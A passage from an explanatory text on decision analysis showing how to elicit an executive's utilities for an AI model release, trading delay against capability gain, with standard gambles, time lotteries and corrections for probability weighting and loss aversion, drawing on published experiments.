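A third gamble can serve as a check, with a middling outcome as the sure option, such as half the gain after 13 weeks. The formula gives this outcome a utility of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.46, so the executive should be indifferent when the gamble has about a 46% chance of success. If they say 60%, the assumption of linear utilities may be wrong. That answer would fit the same weights if the halfway point on each attribute had a utility of about 0.63 rather than 0.5.

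The last column of the table shows, though, that this check is poor at catching errors in the weights. The utility of the middling outcome is 0.25 + 0.25(kD + kC), so it depends only on the sum of the weights. An executive who overstated kD by 0.05 and understated kC by the same amount would still pass.

A direct trade-off question, which involves no probabilities, would catch that error. The interviewer asks how large a gain the executive would need from an immediate release to make it exactly as good as the full gain after 26 weeks. The weights imply an answer of 47%. If the executive says 70%, something is wrong with the answer of 0.60 for the late release. With linear utilities, an immediate release with 70% of the gain has a utility of at least 0.70 whatever the value of kD, so it can't be exactly as good as an outcome with a utility of 0.60. The interviewer should then show the executive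 the conflict and ask which answer they want to change, because averaging the two would produce a number the executive never endorsed.

A similar question at the other end of the scale tests the interaction. How large a gain after 26 weeks would be as good as an immediate release with no gain? The weights imply 0.25/0.60, or 42%. So avoiding the 26-week wait should be worth 42 points of gain when the alternative is a poor model, and 53 points when it is an excellent one. If the executive gives the same number of points in both cases, the additive form may describe their preferences better.

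Keeney let Nair check his answer. A computer program took a range of possible indifference probabilities and calculated what each would imply for two other outcomes, one of which had every attribute at a utility of 0.5. Nair studied the results and kept his original answer of 0.67.

Another check is to compare the weights with a series of ordinary choices. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. After working out each pilot's utility function, the researchers asked the pilot to choose the better landing in each of 40 pairs. They considered the match between the choices and the utility functions satisfactory. In the life-satisfaction survey, Cooper and colleagues added four gambles to the four needed to calculate each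 person's utilities. A model fitted to all eight choices met a usual standard for good fit for only 53% of participants. The participants were members of the public answering online without an interviewer. Executives who can ask questions may do better, but it would still be unwise to skip the checks.

### Varying the outcome instead of the probability

An interviewer can also fix the probability and vary the sure outcome until the respondent is indifferent between it and the gamble. This sure outcome is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. The test for utility independence also used certainty equivalents.

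Certainty equivalents are useful for finding the shape of a single-attribute utility. Retained earnings at Woodward-Clyde could range from 0% to 8% of fees. Nair considered an even chance of 0% or 8% to be as good as a certain 2%, so 2% had a utility of 0.5. He considered an even chance of 2% or 8% to be as good as a certain 4%, so 4% had a utility of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. As a check, Keeney asked him to compare a certain 4% with a 75% chance of 8% and a 25% chance of 0%. Nair was indifferent, which was consistent with his earlier answers. His utility was far from linear, since the first 2 percentage points were worth as much to him as the other 6.

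The same method can find the weights. Suppose the untested training method has a 50% chance of success. The interviewer asks how large a gain, released immediately, would be as good as trying it. Our executive should say 33%, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5. The interviewer then asks how large the gain would have to be if it came after 26 weeks. The executive should say 83%, because 0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5. Solving for the weights from these two answers gives 0.25 and 0.60 again.

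Respondents may find this version easier because they only have to imagine a coin toss. But the interviewer has to know the shape of uC to turn the answers into weights, whereas the standard gamble gives the weights directly. Some people will also have no answer. If kC were 0.4, for example, even the full gain after 26 weeks would be worse than the coin toss, and the interviewer would have to start again with a lower chance of success.

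### Outcomes that are hard to imagine

Even with a good story, an immediate release with no capability gain is strange to value, because it's unclear why a company would release a new model that is no better than the old one. Some executives will call it pointless. Others will assume that the new model has some other advantage, such as a lower price, and value that instead. Our executive's 0.25 can't come from sparing customers a wait for improvements, since there are none, so it must come from something else, such as keeping a promise to customers about the launch date. The interviewer should ask what it is, in case the executive has imagined a benefit that isn't in the description.

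An interviewer can avoid this outcome by asking a trade-off question instead. Keeney did this on a larger scale, using trade-off questions about nine pairs of attributes to find the relative sizes of Nair's ten weights, then a single gamble, which he called a "difficult question", to find their absolute size. In the release example, the gamble on the full gain after 26 weeks gives kC = 0.60. If the executive then says that 47% of the gain today would be as good as the full gain after 26 weeks, kD must be about (0.60 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.25. However, the interviewer can then no longer use this trade-off question as a check.

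The other option is to use a less extreme outcome. An immediate release with half the gain is easy to imagine, and with linear utilities its indifference probability should be 0.5 + 0.5kD, or 0.625 for our executive. The interviewer can calculate kD as twice the answer minus 1. But this doubles any error, so an answer uncertain by 5 percentage points either way gives a weight uncertain by 10. *Anchor Levels as a New Tool for Multiattribute Utility* (Wakker et al., 2004) formalises a different technique. Health researchers had already used it to build questions from situations familiar to their subjects, even when the attributes interacted.

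Respondents don't need mathematical training for this. For his doctoral research, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the share of requested blood that was unavailable against the share that expired before use. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but Keeney recalls that the interview went very smoothly.

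### A recent study with patients

A study of breast reconstruction shows the method in practice. Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, interviewed 40 women who were considering or undergoing reconstruction after a mastectomy. Each woman received nine cards, each with a photograph of a possible result and a description of life with it. Four cards showed implant reconstructions ranging from excellent to poor, four showed reconstructions using the patient's own tissue, and one showed no reconstruction.

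The women first ranked the cards and rated them on a scale from 0 to 100. The interviewer then demonstrated the standard gamble with an example about blindness, and used each woman's own favourite and least favourite cards as the best and worst outcomes. For each of the seven cards in between, the gamble began with a 100% chance of the best outcome, and the interviewer lowered this chance until the woman preferred to have the card's outcome for certain. Letting the women choose their own best and worst outcomes was sensible, since 18 of the 40 ranked the cards in ways the researchers did not expect, such as placing a "fair" result among their top three.

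The gambles took 12 minutes on average according to the paper's results section, but 20 to 40 minutes according to its abstract. Nine women had questions or concerns about the gamble process or its length. Only one had difficulty with the rating scale, which took about 3 minutes. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that busy clinics use ratings. The extra minutes matter less for a release decision, and a rating can't replace a utility because it involves no choice under risk.

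The researchers also wanted utilities on the usual health scale, where death is 0, so they used a *chained* gamble, which links two scales through a shared outcome. If a woman's least favourite card has a utility of P₂ on the health scale, and another card has a utility of P₁ on the scale between her least favourite and favourite cards, then the other card's utility on the health scale is P₁ + (1 − P₁)P₂. For example, if P₁ = 0.6 and P₂ = 0.86, this is 0.94. The median utilities of the eight reconstructions on the health scale all fell between 0.92 and 0.99, because any of them was far better than death.

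The same would happen in a release interview if the worst outcome were too extreme. Suppose the worst outcome were the company's bankruptcy instead of a 26-week delay with no gain, and the executive gave the delay a utility of 0.9 on the new scale. The corner outcomes would then have utilities of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.96. An interviewer who changed the probability in steps of 5 percentage points could barely distinguish them.

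## Lotteries over release dates

The calculations so far assume that every week of delay is equally bad. An interviewer can test this by finding the shape of uD, the utility of delay on its own, much as Keeney found the shape of Nair's utility for retained earnings. The interviewer asks about *time lotteries*, in which the outcome is fixed and only its date is uncertain.

The interviewer fixes the capability gain, say at its full level, and asks which certain delay would be exactly as good as a coin toss between releasing now and releasing in 26 weeks. Suppose an executive says 10 weeks. Releasing now has a utility of 1 and releasing in 26 weeks has a utility of 0, so uD(10) = 0.5. The interviewer then asks the same question about a coin toss between 0 and 10 weeks, which gives the delay with a utility of 0.75, and one between 10 and 26 weeks, which gives the delay with a utility of 0.25.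 If the executive answers 4 weeks and 17 weeks, the interviewer can check the answers by asking whether a coin toss between those two is as good as a certain 10 weeks.

### Three shapes and their reasons

This executive's curve is *convex*, meaning it falls steeply at first and then flattens, so early weeks of delay matter more than late ones. Discounting at a constant rate produces such a curve. If a release loses 2% of its remaining value with each week of delay, the first week removes more value than the twentieth because the 2% is taken from a larger amount.

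A *concave* curve starts almost flat and then steepens, which means each week of delay does more harm than the last. This can happen even if no rival releases a comparable model within the 26 weeks, because rivals may come closer every month, and customers who were willing to wait in week 2 may be signing long contracts elsewhere by week 20.

A third executive has a launch event in week 8. Any release date up to then is equally good, but missing the event is much worse. Suppose that uD stays at 1 through week 8, drops to 0.2 in week 9 and then declines steadily to 0. This executive prefers a certain 6-week delay to a coin toss between 0 and 12 weeks, because the coin toss has a 50% chance of missing the event. But they prefer a coin toss between 6 and 14 weeks to a certain 10, because a 10-week delay is sure to miss the event and the coin toss has a 50% chance of making it.

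The table compares these curves with the straight line assumed earlier. The concave curve is 1 − (d/26)². The last two columns use the weights from the earlier interview, 0.25 for delay and 0.60 for capability, and start from a model with the full gain.

| Shape of uD | Delay with utility 0.75 | Delay with utility 0.5 | Delay with utility 0.25 | Points of gain given up to avoid week 1 | Points of gain given up to avoid week 26 |
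|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (2% a week) | 5.3 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Straight line | 6.5 | 13 | 19.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Concave | 13 | 18.4 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Launch event in week 8 | between 8 and 9 | between 8 and 9 | between 8 and 9 | 0 | 0.8 |

All four executives would give up 53 points to avoid a 26-week delay, but they differ on which weeks matter most. The executive with the concave curve would give up very little to avoid a one-week slip at the start. The one with the launch event would give up 43 points to avoid slipping from week 8 to week 9.

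The coin-toss method fails for the launch event because no certain delay has a utility of exactly 0.5. This doesn't violate the continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities rather than dates. The interviewer can go back to the standard gamble and ask what chance of releasing now, with a 26-week delay otherwise, would be as good as a certain 9-week delay. The answer should be 20%.

### Why discounting favours uncertain dates

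Economists usually value an outcome with an uncertain date by discounting it at a constant rate for each possible date, then averaging the discounted values. This model, called *expected discounted utility*, has a surprising consequence for time lotteries.

At a discount rate of 2% a week, a certain 6-week delay scores 0.98⁶ = 0.886. A coin toss between 0 and 12 weeks has the same average delay but scores (1 + 0.98¹²)/2 = 0.892, because releasing six weeks earlier adds 0.114 to the score and releasing six weeks later subtracts only 0.101. The executive should prefer the coin toss unless the certain date is within about 5.6 weeks. The coin toss also scores higher than the certain 6-week delay at any other positive discount rate, and for any other convex discount curve.

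We can also test constant discounting by pushing every date back by eight weeks. The coin toss is then between 8 and 20 weeks, and the equally good certain delay should also move by exactly eight weeks, to 13.6. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) traces this consistency to two principles, that preferences don't depend on the calendar date and that people stick to their earlier plans. The paper extends the test to uncertain postponements, such as an audit of unknown length that would delay either option equally. An executive planning around a launch event with a fixed date will fail the test, and reasonably so.

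### What people choose

Most of the experiments offered people money rather than AI models, and they do not support the prediction that everyone prefers uncertain dates. The respondents most like release decision-makers took part in a survey that Chesson and Viscusi published in 2003. According to *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021), the survey went to 373 business owners and managers and did not reward careful answers. A large fraction preferred the more certain dates, which Chesson and Viscusi attributed to a dislike of unknown odds. *The heterogeneity of time-risk tradeoffs* (Chesson and Viscusi, 2000) used gambles with delayed payoffs to estimate the discount rates of 146 business managers. The rates fell as the gambles moved further into the future, so a single constant rate didn't describe the managers either.

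Onay and Öncüler (2007), in *Intertemporal choice under timing risk*, ran three experiments and concluded that people are averse to uncertain dates. The details are less one-sided. In the first experiment, 55 economics undergraduates imagined receiving 160 Turkish lira, either after 1 or 11 months at stated odds or on a certain date equal to the average. Berman and Kirstein tabulate the results:

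| Chance of the 11-month delay | Certain date | Students choosing the certain date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 75% |
| 50% | 6 months | 62% |
| 80% | 9 months | 22% |

Most students avoided a small chance of a long wait, but most also gambled for a small chance of a short one.

In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020), 196 students each made five choices between options with the same payment and the same average date, where one option's date was more uncertain. The experimenters paid out one choice at random. Almost all the students chose the more certain date at least once, which violates the prediction that people prefer uncertain dates, but a student who tossed a coin for all five questions would have a 97% chance of doing the same. The share of students choosing the more certain date on each question is more informative. It ranged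 from 37% to 73% across ten questions in two versions of the experiment, and averaged 54%. These shares are strong evidence against a universal taste for uncertain dates, but they don't show that people in general dislike them.

*What the Future Holds and When* (Dai, Pachur and colleagues, 2019) repeated Onay and Öncüler's design with 62 adults in Berlin and again found that people chose the certain date more often when the long delay was rare than when the short one was. Another 62 people were not told the probabilities but learned them by drawing sample dates from each option, about six on average, and they showed the opposite pattern. One reason is that small samples often miss rare events, but a second study with 180 adults found a difference between people who were told the odds and people who sampled them even when the samples matched the true odds exactly.

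That result is a reason for caution in release interviews, because an executive's sense of how often projects slip comes from a handful of past launches. If one launch in ten slips badly, someone who has seen six launches has a 53% chance of never having seen a bad slip. The executive may ignore that risk at work but worry about it when an interviewer writes "10%" on a card.

### Explanations, and what each does to the curve

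*Probability weighting*, the tendency to treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, explains the pattern in the Turkish and German data well. People who overweight rare events will fear a 10% chance of a long delay and be drawn to a 20% chance of a short one. For described lotteries, Dai and colleagues' group-level estimates imply that participants treated a 50% chance of the earlier date as if it were about 36%.

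If executives do the same, coin-toss questions will distort uD. Someone who minds every week equally should answer 13 weeks to the first question. If they treat the 50% chance of an immediate release as 36%, they'll answer about 16.6 weeks, and the interviewer will draw a concave curve when theirs is straight. Someone who discounts at 2% a week should answer 11.3 weeks but will say about 15, so their convex curve will look concave too. On this explanation, an analyst should correct the answers before using them.

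Alternatively, people may have a separate attitude to timing risk, and a preference for a known date may be genuine. In that case, the interviewer should not correct the answers. The four axioms don't require convex utility, which comes from the extra assumption that utility equals the discounted value. Suppose instead that an executive's utility is an increasing function of the discounted value. If the function is a logarithm, uD is a straight line, because log(0.98ᵈ) = d × log(0.98). If the function is more concave than a logarithm, uD is concave and the executive prefers a known date to a lottery with the same average delay.

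DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of models, anyone who prefers a known date to an uncertain one even once must violate *stochastic impatience*, the preference for getting the better prize early when two prizes and two dates are paired at random. Suppose one coin toss gives either an excellent model now or a mediocre one in 12 weeks, and another gives either a mediocre model now or an excellent one in 12 weeks. An executive who discounts steadily and strictly prefers known dates must choose the second in some cases like this. That choice isn't obviously foolish, since it avoids the worst result, a mediocre model that is also late, but many impatient people would choose the first.

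DeJarnette and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to accept violations of stochastic impatience, which leaves expected utility intact, so the elicited curve still represents utility in the theorem's sense. The other is to keep stochastic impatience and relax the independence axiom for lotteries whose outcomes fall on different dates, but then the answers are no longer utilities in that sense, and an analyst can't safely average them. A company whose losses mount week by week does not face this choice, because its curve is concave even without any dislike of uncertainty.

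Berman and Kirstein argue that people should maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. For a company that releases one model after another, starting each project when the last one ships, the rate of improvement over many releases depends only on the average delay. The company should therefore be indifferent between a time lottery and its average date, which makes uD a straight line. The argument suits such a company better than a student choosing once. It is hard to test with experiments that force people to choose, because indifferent people could choose either option. Indifference also doesn't explain why, in the choices collected by DeJarnette and colleagues, more people took the safer date when discounting made the uncertain one look most attractive.

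A known release date also helps a company plan, because it can book computing capacity, train its sales staff and tell customers when to expect the change. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) separate this planning advantage from a pure taste for knowing early by using lotteries over things people consume on the spot, such as time watching YouTube, where advance knowledge doesn't change what people consume. Planning can't explain much of what Dai and colleagues found, because they told participants they would learn the date immediately after choosing, but it may matter a great deal in a real company.

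The interviewer should therefore say when the executive will learn the date. For example, an executive might find a coin toss between 8 and 20 weeks as good as a certain 13 weeks if they learn the result today, but only as good as a certain 15 weeks if they learn it in week 8. The two-week difference measures how much the executive dislikes being unable to plan. The interviewer should include this inability to plan in the description of the outcome, because waiting without knowing the date is different from waiting for a known date. Otherwise, uD will look more concave than it is, and the company will underestimate how bad a delay announced well in advance would be. In this example, it would give a certain 15 weeks the score that a certain 13 weeks should have.

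### Delays with no end date

Some delays have neither a stated release date nor stated odds, like Anthropic's pause on general releases until its misuse classifiers improved. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023) call this *time ambiguity*, meaning that people know little or nothing about how long they will wait. They identified only one existing experimental design for studying it, so there is far less evidence on it than on lotteries with stated odds.

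The curve uD can't value an open-ended pause by itself, because the calculation needs a probability for each release date. The interviewer therefore starts by asking the executive how likely each date is. Suppose the executive expects a 50% chance of a 6-week delay, a 30% chance of 12 weeks and a 20% chance of 26 weeks. The interviewer then offers a lottery with those odds, and the executive says it is as good as a certain delay of 12 weeks. Finally, the interviewer asks about the open-ended pause, and the executive says it is as good as a certain delay of 16 weeks. The extra four weeks come from not knowing the odds, or from a suspicion that the stated expectations were too optimistic. An interviewer who asked only about the pause would have attributed the extra weeks to the executive's dislike of delay. The executive may also fear a delay of more than 26 weeks, which is outside the range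 for which the weights hold.

### Keeping patience and risk apart

Lotteries are a better source for uD than the discount rate a company's finance department already uses, because a curve built from a discount rate can have the wrong shape. The executive from the earlier interview was as happy with 47% of the gain today as with all of it in 26 weeks. If value is the gain multiplied by a discount factor, this implies a discount rate of 2.9% a week. Under a curve built from that rate, a coin toss between delays of 0 and 26 weeks would be as good as a certain delay of 10.6 weeks. The executive's uD was a straight line, so the coin toss was actually as good as a certain delay of 13 weeks.

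The 2.9% discount rate may not measure patience correctly, because it assumes that 47% of the gain is worth 47% as much as the full gain. If the first improvements are the most valuable, so that the value of a gain is the square root of its size, 47% of the gain is worth 68% as much. The discount rate then drops to 1.5% a week, and about half of the apparent impatience came from the diminishing value of capability gains.

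Inferring a discount rate from answers to lottery questions is no safer. An executive may answer 15 weeks to the first coin-toss question because they dislike uncertainty. No positive discount rate can produce an answer later than 13 weeks, so an analyst who attributed the answer to discounting alone would have to conclude that the company gains value by waiting.

Attitudes to time and risk seem to be related. Epper and Fehr-Duda argue that because the future is always uncertain, a person who distorts probabilities will also show it in choices about time, even when nobody mentions a lottery. But the two measurements aren't interchangeable, even if they share a cause. Fidanoski, Dixit and Ortmann (2025), in *Risky Intertemporal Choices Have A Common Value Function*, re-ran a 2018 experiment that had found one model sufficient for both kinds of choice. They found that people valued outcomes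 the same way in both, but turned those values into choices differently.

Risk may also change how impatient people appear. Reddinger (2025) points out that only an immediate outcome can be certain, because something may always prevent a later one. A preference for certainty therefore looks like impatience, and adding risk may reduce the appeal of an immediate reward more than that of a delayed one. A committee that seems very impatient when an immediate release is certain might seem more patient if that release could also fall through.

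## Errors in answers to lottery questions, and their correction

The preference for certainty also affects answers to the standard gamble, because one of its two options is always a sure outcome. This and other systematic errors arise even when nobody is pressing the executive for a particular answer, and they can substantially change the weights found earlier (0.25 for delay and 0.60 for capability).

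### What certainty does to a choice

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published two choices between sums of money that many people answer in a way no utility function can explain. The table restates them as release options.

| Option | Full gain today | 90% of the gain today | No gain after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

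An executive chooses first between A and B, then between C and D. In the money version, most people pick A and D, which violates the independence axiom. A and B both contain an 89% chance of the middle outcome, and replacing it with the worst outcome turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. If u is the utility of the middle outcome, preferring A to B requires 0.11u > 0.10, and preferring D to C requires 0.11u < 0.10. For the executive in the running example, u is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925, so they should choose A and C.

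The usual explanation is the *certainty effect*. Moving from A to B ends a guarantee by raising the chance of the worst outcome from 0% to 1%, but hardly anyone notices the same one-point increase from 89% to 90% when moving from C to D.

Professionals make the same pair of choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a version of these choices to 156 money managers at a workshop, with payoffs that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. When one option was a sure $25,000, 68% took it. When the researchers removed the same $25,000 from both options in one of the three possible cases, 77% took the riskier option. Overall, 53% of the managers gave the combination of answers that violates independence.

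In a standard gamble, the certainty effect makes respondents overvalue the sure outcome. They then demand a higher chance of success before gambling, so the interviewer records too high a utility for that outcome.

### Probability weighting

The certainty effect is one case of probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman measured the whole pattern by asking 25 graduate students, over three one-hour sessions, to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. The two researchers summarised such answers with the function

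w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives in the choice. If γ is 1, there is no distortion. The median values were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With 0.61, a 10% chance counts as 19%, 25% as 29%, 60% as 47% and 90% as 71%.

If this is the executive's only error, the late release has a utility of 0.47 rather than 0.60, because they treated the 60% in their answer about it as 47%. Likewise, they treated 25% as 29%, so the utility of an immediate release with no gain rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

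### Loss aversion

Loss aversion has a separate effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the median student would accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome paid about $202. The median estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ, which is how many times as heavily a loss counts as an equal gain, was 2.25.

A standard gamble seems to involve no losses, since the executive owns neither option. However, the sure outcome stays the same from question to question while the probabilities change, so respondents tend to treat it as something they already have. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, cite four studies that support this. (In a company, a business target may become the reference point instead.)

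Let the sure outcome have utility u. Measured from there, the best outcome is a gain of 1 − u and the worst is a loss of u. The respondent is indifferent when the weighted gain balances the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u.

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)].

To see the effect of loss aversion alone, suppose someone doesn't distort probabilities and the sure outcome has a utility of 0.5. They should be indifferent at a 50% chance of success. With a λ of 2.25, they will require a 69% chance.

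### Two questions with different answers

Such errors would be hard to detect if they affected every method of measuring utility equally. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, compared two methods by asking people for a certainty equivalent and then using the answer in a question that asked for a probability, or the reverse. Someone who answered consistently would return to the starting value. Instead, questions that ask for a probability, like the standard gamble, produced systematically higher utilities than questions that ask for a certainty equivalent.

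A 2005 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues shows how much answers can differ between two ways of asking about the same trade-off. They asked 65 economics students in Murcia to imagine living 13 years with moderate pain and some difficulty walking, washing and dressing. The median student considered this as good as a gamble with a 58% chance of 13 years in full health and a 42% chance of immediate death. In a later session, the researchers offered each student the gamble with that student's own probability and asked how many years in the same poor health would be as good. Consistent students would have answered 13, but the median answer was 17. When the experiment used 24 and 38 years instead of 13, the median answers were 27 and 42.

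If every year counts equally, the first answer implies a utility of 0.58 for the health state, and the second implies about 0.58 × 13/17 = 0.44. Loss aversion can explain the difference. When the number of years varies, the sure outcome is no longer a fixed point for measuring losses, so the gamble looks less threatening.

An interviewer can run this test on the executive. Half the gain today should be as good as the untested training method with a 62.5% chance of success. A few days later, the interviewer offers the method with that chance of success and asks what immediate gain would be as good. If the executive answers 65% of the gain instead of 50%, the executive is being inconsistent in the same way as the students, and the two weights are probably too high.

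### Removing the sure outcome

If much of the error comes from offering a certain outcome, the interviewer can make both options gambles, as in the *lottery equivalents* method that McCord and de Neufville proposed in 1986.

To find kC, the interviewer offers the executive a choice between two lotteries, each of which gives the worst outcome if lost. One has a 35% chance of the full gain after 26 weeks, and the other has a chance r of the best outcome. The interviewer varies r until the executive is indifferent between them. Expected utility then gives 0.35 × kC = r, so kC = r/0.35. An executive with a kC of 0.60 should answer 21%.

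Bleichrodt and colleagues used a 35% chance because earlier studies had found little distortion near that probability. The table gives the utilities implied by the median answers for the health state described above. The middle column assumes that every year counts equally.

| Years in the health state | Standard gamble | Certainty equivalent | Lottery equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
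| 24 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 38 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The lottery equivalents are lower than the standard-gamble answers, as expected if certainty inflates the latter. They also vary less. If the quality of health and its duration can be valued separately, as is usually assumed, the figures in each column should be equal. The researchers could reject equality for the standard gamble but not for the lottery equivalents.

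The respondent has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing, which is harder. Dividing by 0.35 also nearly triples any error, so an answer that is off by 5 percentage points changes the weight by 0.14. Probability weighting can still distort the result, because r is always smaller than 35% and people may overweight it. For someone with the 1992 parameters and a true utility of 0.5, the method would give only about 0.24.

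### Making the weighting cancel

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, developed a method that the distortion does not affect. They call it the trade-off method, although it uses gambles, unlike the direct trade-off questions discussed earlier. The interviewer keeps the probability fixed and looks for a series of outcomes separated by equal steps in utility, rather than asking how likely something must be.

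Applied to the release example, it could work like this:

1. The interviewer describes two coin tosses. In the first, heads means no gain after 26 weeks and tails means no gain after 30 weeks. In the second, tails is worse, with no gain after 43 weeks, so heads has to be better to make up for it. The interviewer asks what delay on heads, still with no gain, would make the second coin toss as good as the first. The executive says 13 weeks.
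2. The interviewer puts that answer on the heads side of the first coin toss and asks again. The executive now says no delay at all.
3. There is no delay left to remove, so the next questions ask about the size of an immediate gain. The executive answers 17%, then 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%.

Each answer makes up for the same 13 extra weeks of delay on tails, so all eight steps are worth the same amount of utility. Two of the eight steps lead from the worst outcome to an immediate release with no gain, so kD is 2/8 = 0.25. For kC, the interviewer asks which immediate gain would be as good as the full gain after 26 weeks. An answer of 47% lies 4.8 steps above the worst outcome, so kC is 4.8/8 = 0.60.

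These answers come from an executive who doesn't distort probabilities. Someone who treats a 50% chance as 42% needs a bigger improvement on heads to make up for the same loss on tails, so each step is nearly 40% larger and there are fewer of them. The steps are still equal to one another, and kD is still a quarter of the distance from worst to best.

The interviewer doesn't need to know the probability. Wakker and Deneffe point out that an uncertain event, such as the success of an operation, can replace the coin, provided the respondent considers it equally likely in every question. An interviewer at an AI company could use "the training run works" in place of heads, so the executive wouldn't have to accept a stated probability that they don't believe.

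Wakker and Deneffe ran two experiments, one about money and one in which they asked 54 people, including 24 medical residents, about years of life. People were more risk-averse about years of life than about money, but the trade-off method produced similarly curved utilities for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra risk aversion came from departures from expected utility, such as distorted probabilities, which other methods would have mixed into the utilities.

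The method takes more of the respondent's time. Our executive answers nine questions instead of two, and each of the first eight involves four outcomes. Because each answer is used in the next question, a mistake at the start affects the whole series. The method also doesn't fully remove loss aversion. If the executive has promised customers half the gain and regards anything less as a loss, steps below that point aren't comparable with steps above it.

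### Correcting the answers by formula

The third remedy needs no further input from the respondent. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed correcting ordinary standard-gamble answers with the formula for u given above, using typical values for the three parameters. They recommend it when the analyst can't resolve the inconsistencies by talking with the respondent. In their experiment, the correction removed the gap between standard-gamble answers and certainty equivalents.

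For the full gain after 26 weeks, the executive's 60% counts as 0.474 for gains, and the remaining 40% counts as 0.392 for losses. The corrected utility is therefore 0.474/(0.474 + 2.25 × 0.392) = 0.35. For immediate release with no gain, the corrected utility is 0.291/(0.291 + 2.25 × 0.626) = 0.17.

| Correction | kD | kC | Immediate gain as good as the full gain after 26 weeks | Share of the gain given up to avoid 26 weeks |
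|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.60 | 47% | 53% |
| Weighting only | 0.29 | 0.47 | 26% | 74% |
| Weighting and loss aversion | 0.17 | 0.35 | 22% | 78% |

Correcting the answers raises the trade-off rate near the best outcome from about 2.1 points of gain a week to 3.0. The executive now seems to mind delay much more there, because the uncorrected answers overstated the value of a certain but late release. The two weights now add up to only 0.52, so the interaction between early release and capability is much stronger. But for a model with only 20% of the gain, the executive would give up less to avoid the first week of delay, about 1.2 points instead of 1.4.

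Loss aversion lowers both weights substantially but adds only 4 percentage points to the share given up, so its exact size matters little here. Brown and colleagues pooled published estimates of loss aversion in 2024 and found an average just under 2. With a λ of 2 instead of 2.25, the share is 77%, and with 1.5 it is 73%.

More recent estimates of probability weighting also show less distortion than those of 1992. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found a mean sensitivity to probabilities of 0.68, where 1 means no distortion. Their average covers several versions of the weighting function, so it is only a rough replacement for the 1992 values. Using it for both gains and losses, with a λ of 2, gives a share of 75%.

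### Whose parameters?

The formula assumes that the executive makes the same errors as the average participant in an experiment. If an executive makes no errors, the formula would wrongly lower an accurate answer of 0.60 to 0.35. Many people may be closer to that executive than to the average participant. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) reports an experiment in which undergraduates and MBA students faced real losses. Most behaved as if they looked only at the net payment, even when the experimenters presented part of it as a loss. Correcting such a person's answers for loss aversion would introduce an error.

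Researchers also disagree about how general loss aversion is. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, defend it against claims in several papers that it depends on context and disappears when stakes are small. They argue that the definition of loss aversion in these papers can confuse it with probability weighting and other effects.

The 1992 parameters don't work well even for groups. Bleichrodt and colleagues used five methods to measure utilities for two health states and three durations, which gave 60 comparisons between methods. Under expected utility, 44 of the 60 differences were statistically significant. Correcting with the 1992 parameters reduced that to 33. Correcting with parameters fitted to the students' own answers still left 15, even though the researchers had chosen those parameters to make the differences small.

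Correcting with the 1992 parameters can widen a discrepancy. In the 13-year case, the correction lowers the standard-gamble utility from 0.58 to 0.34 and raises the lottery-equivalent utility from 0.46 to 0.68, so a gap of 0.12 becomes a gap of 0.34 in the opposite direction. This is probably because these students overweighted small chances much less than the 1992 participants did.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters could overcorrect answers to a standard gamble. They estimated the parameters by varying sure amounts of money, whereas a standard gamble varies the probability. Imai and colleagues found that lists of choices with varying probabilities show less distortion than lists with varying sure amounts, and some show the opposite distortion. The method of questioning was the best predictor of the estimates, but all the study characteristics together explained only about a fifth of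 the variation in sensitivity to probabilities.

Still, the direction of the correction for this executive does not depend on the exact parameters. The six sets that Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted to their students' answers imply shares between 64% and 72%, well above the uncorrected 53%. Measuring the executive's own parameters would be better than using other people's, but takes time. The students in Murcia, for example, attended five one-hour sessions.

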